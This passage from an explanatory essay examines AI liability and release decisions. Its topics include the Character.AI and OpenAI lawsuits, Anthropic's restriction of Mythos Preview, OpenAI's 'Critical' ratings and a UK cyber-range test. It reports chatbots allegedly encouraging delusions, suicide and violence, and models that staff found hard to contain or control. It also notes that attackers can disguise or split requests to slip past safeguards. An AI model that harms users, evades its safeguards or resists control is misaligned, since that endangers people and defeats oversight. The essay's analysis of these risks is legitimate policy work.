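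Either way, the ruling does not establish that the chatbot was defective or that it caused the death, because a court considering a motion to dismiss assumes the complaint's facts are true and asks only whether they would support a claim. Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and several others, so no jury decided those questions.

The ruling still influenced later cases. K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) reports that people now sue over the way a chatbot interacts with users, missing safety features, and negligent testing or monitoring, as well as inadequate warnings. A developer that promises to monitor a known danger and does it badly could therefore face one claim for the design and another for the monitoring.

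On October 29, 2025, five months after the ruling, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by November 25. Until then, it limited them to two hours a day. The company said regulators had asked how such conversations might affect teenagers even when its content controls worked perfectly.

That concern is a good reason to remove the feature instead of adding another filter. Software can flag a dangerous message, but growing dependence on a chatbot may not show in any single message. The restriction relies on the company knowing who is under 18, so a teenager who passes for an adult can get around it. Adults kept the feature, and teenagers could still use the service in other ways, such as making videos and stories.

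Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. Investors had once valued it at more than $1 billion, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). In December, the company announced that a buyer had bid just over $32 million for its platform, excluding the accounts and data of users under 18. A bankrupt firm can pay only limited damages, whatever a jury awards, which is one of Shavell's reasons for preferring safety rules to liability.

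### The states' cases against OpenAI

On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, following a suit by Florida in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026), the complaints allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence.

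OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry. It also faces more than a dozen private lawsuits over alleged harms.

Florida's attorney general had already announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April, after a shooting at Florida State University that killed two people. *When AI advice enters a murder case* (Currier, 2026) quotes a Politico report in which the attorney general said ChatGPT had "offered significant advice" to the suspected gunman. This was a prosecutor's preliminary view, not a court's finding.

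Some of the private cases may depend on whether ChatGPT counts as a product. OpenAI calls it a "software based service" in court filings, and according to the National Law Review, that description would probably decide the matter if a court accepted it. AI companies may also invoke Section 230, a US law that generally protects websites from liability for what other people post, though it applies less naturally to text that a company's own model writes.

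The states allege that OpenAI misled the public about safety. A company could in principle answer that allegation by describing the risks more honestly and leaving the product unchanged. The claims of defective design put more pressure on OpenAI to change how ChatGPT works.

Congress could settle whether AI is a product or a service by passing the AI LEAD Act, a bill that would apply product liability to AI systems. According to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, critics worry that the bill would discourage start-ups and argue that existing law is sufficient, while supporters say the lack of clear rules lets companies avoid responsibility.

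### Why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, decided not to offer Claude Mythos Preview to the public, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. Instead, it gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software.

Epoch AI, a research group, examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but a less clear practical gain in finding them. The jump in exploitation supports the restriction, because a model that turns known flaws into working attacks makes every delay in installing fixes more dangerous.

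Limited access gave defenders some time and allowed Anthropic to withdraw the model if necessary, but it would not have undone an attack that had already happened. On June 9, about two months later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, according to the company's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026).

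When Anthropic sends a suspicious request to a weaker model instead of refusing it, an honest programmer whose request was flagged by mistake still gets an answer, so Anthropic can flag requests more readily. But the safeguard only works if it detects the dangerous request, which an attacker can try to disguise or split into harmless-looking parts.

### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI rates its models' dangerous abilities under its *Preparedness Framework*. The April 2025 version concentrates on severe harms, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and also considers whether the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. Models rated "High" need adequate safeguards before release, and those rated "Critical" also need them during development. If a model is rated "Critical", the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified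 safeguards that meet the "Critical" standard.

In cybersecurity, a model reaches "Critical" if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI gave this rating to GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra and released both.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the two models on its hardest simulated company network and reported the results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026). Both models broke in without human help in every completed run, GPT-6.2 Astra at a median cost of $168. The institute concluded that the result supports the "Critical" rating. However, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

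The institute had also switched off the models' safeguards, as a capability test must, but the public gets the models with their safeguards on. The test therefore shows how much damage could follow if the safeguards failed, but not how often they would fail. Under the 2025 framework, a "Critical" rating does not by itself forbid release, so any argument for releasing such a model must depend on its safeguards.

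OpenAI's framework is stricter than the AI Act in one respect, because it can stop a model's development as well as its release. But OpenAI writes the framework, rates its own models and judges whether its safeguards are sufficient. The 2025 version also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first announce the change and conclude that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

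### Doubts inside the companies

In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026), Axios reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. These models were reportedly far more powerful than the public ones and had proved hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

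OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

The report is evidence of serious concern among people who know the models well, but it does not show how many employees share that concern or how likely the models are to cause harm. Anthropic is right that a model can do damage before release, as the Medicare breach showed. If a model is hard to control in tests, keeping it from customers removes one source of risk, but the company may also need to restrict what its own staff let it do.

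### Where no rule forbids release

Most of these rules and decisions depend on how severe the harm would be, and few depend directly on whether people can detect the harm, undo it or recall the product.

| Rule or decision | What it mainly turns on | Effect on release |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, original bans | Severity | Forbids it |
| AI Act, bans on abusive sexual material | Severity and reliable prevention | Forbids it if safeguards are inadequate |
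| AI Act, Article 9 | Severity and the feasibility of a safer design | Will require acceptable remaining risk |
| AI Act, Article 72 | Detectability | Does not prevent it |
| US design-defect law | Severity and a reasonable alternative design | Makes it costly after an injury |
| EU product liability | Type of harm, and control through updates | Makes it costly after an injury |
| Character.AI's limit for minors | Severity, and harm that filters may not detect | Withdrew one feature from one group |
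| Restriction of Mythos Preview | Severity | Limited access to selected organisations |
| OpenAI's "Critical" rating | Severity and reversibility | Allows it only with adequate safeguards |

Elsewhere in the AI Act, the recital on monitoring (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure among the incidents that developers must report. But developers report the disruption after it happens, when it is too late to decide against releasing the system.

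Financial market rules come closest to forbidding the release of the spoofing agent. They prohibit spoofing and require firms that trade by algorithm to test their systems and limit their orders. These duties fall mainly on the broker that connects the agent to the market. A developer that only supplies the agent has fewer obligations, and courts have not settled how to attribute an AI system's intent or knowledge to a person or firm.

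The gap is wider for a downloadable model that can attack hospitals. The AI Act does not ban such a model by name, but it requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Article 93 also allows the European Commission to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, though that power is of little use once people have downloaded the model. In the United States, no general federal law requires developers to get approval before publishing a model's weights.
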